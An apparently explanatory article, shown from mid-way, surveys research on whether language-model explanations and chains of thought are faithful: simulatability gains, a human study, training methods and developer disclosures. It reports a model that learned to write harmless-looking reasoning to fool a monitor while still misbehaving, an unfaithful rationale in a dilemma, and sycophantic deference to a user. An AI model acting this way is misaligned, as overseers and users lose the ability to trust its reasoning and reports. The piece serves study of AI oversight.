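| Model | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalised gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
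| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the maximum. The gains grew steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the closed models, and more reasoning effort made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation addressed to the user helped more than the chain of thought and was much shorter, averaging 135 words compared with 722.

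Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". That is a little too strong, because the count includes cases where the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation. But the term does fit other cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men.

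Of the seven datasets, the dilemmas had the lowest normalised gain, at 6.0 per cent, and diabetes had the highest, at 42.8 per cent. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent, so observers would have done better without its explanations.

Inconsistent answers account for some of the shortfall, since nobody can reliably predict a choice that varies from run to run. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the gain from the models' explanations. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall. They add that a perfectly faithful model would mention its own uncertainty, which they never saw a model do.

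### Does the gain come from self-knowledge?

An explanation could help an observer simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but came from another family. The models' own explanations were more helpful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of their own reasons that an outsider lacks.

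In the same results, that advantage is small. In the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes, so the substitutes provided 88 per cent of the benefit. In the other families they provided 91 to 95 per cent. The models that wrote the substitutes took no part in the decisions and could only offer plausible reasons for them, so plausibility seems to produce most of the gain.

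Some of the benefit may not depend on the reasons given, because any firm defence of the first answer might have had a similar effect. Without explanations, the observers predicted too often that the model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4 per cent of the time without the explanation and 18.2 per cent with it. The two observers that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 points from them, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

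Even perfect predictions would not show how the model reached its answers. To price the coat, a model might take off 25 per cent and then 10 per cent, or it might multiply £80 by 0.675 in one step. Both methods give £54 and match at every other starting price, so an explanation that described the wrong one would predict the answers just as well. The measure can also miss any cause that stays the same in both questions. If a model favours the first option and the options stay in the same order, an explanation that omits this bias may score as well as one that mentions it.

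### People gained more confidence than accuracy

The observers in that study were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. This increase could be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

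The benefit varied with the kind of follow-up question. Accuracy rose from 76 to 82 per cent when the researchers had made the follow-up by adding a relevant fact to the original question, but fell from 56 to 54 per cent when GPT-3.5 had written it. People did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. A persuasive detail that did not determine the next answer could mislead them. For example, one participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

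Language models acting as observers gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These figures are hard to compare with the human results because the models could decline to predict, which seems to have counted as an error. On one set of yes/no follow-ups, the weaker model scored 40.5 per cent before it saw any explanation, which is worse than guessing. Explanations may have raised its score partly by making it more willing to predict. The model observers also agreed with the human participants on only about 60 per cent of predictions. People may therefore learn less from explanations than the results of Mayne and colleagues suggest.

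### How much should a reader presume?

Barez and colleagues are more concerned about the consequences of trusting untested explanations. They surveyed the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and had at least eight pages. Their aim was to estimate how often researchers rely on a chain of thought as an account of the model's computation.

A program extracted the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, any section on limitations, and the text around words related to interpretability. GPT-4o then read up to 12,000 characters of these excerpts and assigned the paper to one of five levels:

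- The paper makes no claim about interpretability.
- It mentions interpretability only in passing.
- It presents the reasoning to people as an explanation, but its main results do not depend on this (15.2 per cent).
- Its method treats the reasoning as an account of the computation, for instance by reading it to diagnose errors (18.6 per cent).
- It relies on the reasoning for safety or to justify using the system (3.1 per cent).

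The last two levels account for 217 papers (21.7 per cent). The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13.

These estimates are rough. GPT-4o could have missed a test or a warning outside the excerpts, and a paper that used none of the listed words counted as making no claim. The researchers made extra manual checks in the three high-stakes fields, but the samples there are small. If the 35 medical papers were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 56 per cent. The survey ends in mid-2025, and it does not measure how often relying on the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion.

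The two sides partly agree, and Noah Siegel is an author of both papers. Barez and colleagues accept that an explanation based on textbook medicine can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model reached it by recalling a similar case. They want researchers to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but to test them and report the results before calling a system interpretable. Mayne and colleagues accept that unfaithful explanations are widespread, and that an average gain may not be enough where a single failure would be serious.

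Both papers therefore support checking, but Mayne and colleagues treat an unchecked explanation as useful evidence, while Barez and colleagues treat it as insufficient. The cautious view seems better supported for a reader with one answer, who cannot tell whether its explanation is one of those that help or one of the 6 to 15 per cent that left every observer wrong. Someone who has to predict thousands of answers will still benefit from a gain of 8 or 10 points.

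### Training a model to explain itself predictably

If good explanations make a model easier to predict, developers can use prediction as a reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with gpt-oss-120b and models from the Qwen3 family, on questions with two options. Their method has five steps:

1. Prepare pairs of related questions. In one experiment, the first question contains a hint, such as the user's opinion, and the second is the same question without the hint. In another, a language model writes a closely related question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
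2. Have the model reason about both questions and answer them.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the first question with the reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer to the second. If the prediction is correct, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the reasoning fails, have the model rewrite it up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. In the hint experiment, the rewrite states openly that the hint influenced the answer.
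5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more probable and the failed reasoning less probable. Repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

For each question, the last step reduces this quantity:

loss = −R × log p(success) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(failure))

Here p(success) and p(failure) are the probabilities that the model gives to the successful and failed responses. The weight R depends on whether seeing the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

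The training does not discourage the model from following hints. A model that defers to the user can earn the reward by admitting it. In one example, a user has eaten a husband's last doughnut, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and suggests that the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered no. (Hase and Potts write that the earlier reasoning did not mention the user's opinion, but the response they print does mention it. What it lacked was any admission that the opinion had mattered.)

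A simulator that blamed the hint every time would catch every case of influence, so the researchers used a score that also penalises false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised the share of influenced answers detected from 12 to 87 per cent, while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent. At a false alarm rate of exactly 3 per cent, the score would rise from 0.34 to 0.92. Across four datasets, the score of gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points. The improvement extended to kinds of hint absent from training. Asking a Qwen model for faithful reasoning helped much less, and the best prompt scored 25 points below the trained model.

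Training helped less when the hint was against an option, for example by labelling it incorrect. In Qwen3 235B, training raised the score from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against one.

Training on the other related questions, which contained no hints, improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On SNLI and one set of ethics questions, part of this gain came from better reasoning, as the advantage of reading the reasoning over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on the ethics questions. On another ethics set and on legal questions, the simulator improved because the answers themselves became easier to predict. It did not improve on general MMLU questions. Training on hints did not help with the other related questions, and training on those questions did not help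 with hints. The models also usually lost 1 or 2 points of accuracy on the task itself.

The method can therefore teach a model to report a known kind of influence. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the influence is more likely to be something nobody has identified, such as a familiar phrase in one of the options. The tests without hints are closer to that situation, and the gains on them were small.

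Rewarding a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also teach it to hide misbehavior. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, and the model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. Counterfactual simulation training reduces the incentive to hide misbehavior, because it rewards honest admissions. But the simulator checks only whether the text predicts the model's answer, and text can do that without describing how the model reached the answer.

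### Training for consistency

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it does not directly penalise a model for contradicting itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a score for how well related answers fit together. In the simplest version, a pair of answers scores 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. Training then tries to maximise

ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

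where λ sets how much consistency counts.

The coat question shows why training must keep the ordinary objective. Suppose a model answers £52 in 60 per cent of runs and the correct £54 in 40 per cent, whatever the order of the options. Its independent answers to two orderings agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the average score is −0.48. A model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score of 0, whether that answer was £54 or £52.

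Training on consistency alone would probably make this model worse. If the share of £52 answers rose from 60 to 70 per cent, agreement would rise from 52 to 58 per cent, and if the share fell to 50 per cent, agreement would fall to 50 per cent too. Small improvements in consistency therefore move the model towards the wrong answer. Training could also remove the occasional £54, which gives a user who asks again a reason to doubt £52. A majority vote would pick the same wrong answer, but it would leave the model unchanged, so a user who asked again could still see £54.

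Pres and colleagues recognise that a model could score well on consistency without being useful, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining the score with training that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. They warn that consistency may make models too rigid when their answers should depend on context, and cite experiments in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. Their paper argues for a research programme but does not test it as a whole.

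The proposal also covers agreement between what a model does and what it writes about itself. If a model writes that it compounds discounts but adds them instead, training could make the two agree by changing either the description or the behaviour. Counterfactual simulation training mainly changes the description. The user would then get a faithful explanation of a wrong price, which helps only if the user reads it and notices the mistake.

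### What developers publish

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their models' reasoning by mid-October 2026. They rated all three developers "partial" on faithfulness. None reported a full set of tests for post-hoc rationalisation, computation that the text does not reflect, and information hidden in the choice of words.

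Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful thinking as part of an automated audit of each model's behaviour. According to Davies and Bearman, these scores show that the problem persists but is becoming less common in more powerful models. The scores are fairly recent. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic stated that it had no viable tests dedicated to faithfulness.

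OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that the model can do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind has published measurements of how readable Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is. The company's safety reports do not regularly include faithfulness tests, although its researchers have studied faithfulness separately.

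The developers define and test faithfulness differently, so a reader cannot use their scores to rank the models. Most of the results come from the developers' own tests, which outside researchers could not repeat without access to the raw reasoning. Even if the scores were comparable, they would only show how faithful a model's explanations are on average, and a reader could not use them to tell whether a particular explanation is faithful.

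### Checks on a single answer

A reader can test one answer in several ways. Starting a new conversation for each question is best, because a model that can see its first reply may simply defend it.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Work through the steps and match the result to the letter | A faulty step, or sound reasoning followed by the wrong option | A valid argument that had nothing to do with the choice |
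| Look up the main fact in a reliable source | A false or invented fact | A true fact that does not settle the question |
| Ask the same question several times | An answer that varies by chance | A mistake that the model makes every time |
| Put the options in a different order | A preference for a position or letter | A mistaken belief about the content |
| Remove any opinion or suggested answer from the prompt | An answer that depended on the hint | A hint that the reader has not noticed |
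| Ask the question without the options | An option that the model chose because it looked right or came closest | A mistake that the model makes with or without options |
| Change a fact that the explanation treats as decisive | An explanation that does not match how the model answers | A different process that leads to the same answers |

The first two checks test whether the answer is right, and the others test what the answer depends on. Answers can vary by chance, so one changed answer after reordering the options or removing a hint proves little, and asking each version several times makes the comparison more reliable. Asking the model to find its own mistake is less useful, because models often invent an error when the prompt implies there is one.

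The last check applies the idea behind simulatability gain to a single explanation. For example, the model might write that it took 25 per cent off the coat and then 10 per cent off what was left. If the reader changes the second discount to 20 per cent, that method gives £48, while adding the discounts gives £44. An answer of £44 would be evidence against the explanation, and £48 would be some reason to expect the same method next time. The reader should write down the expected price before asking the model, because an explanation can make people more confident in their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate.
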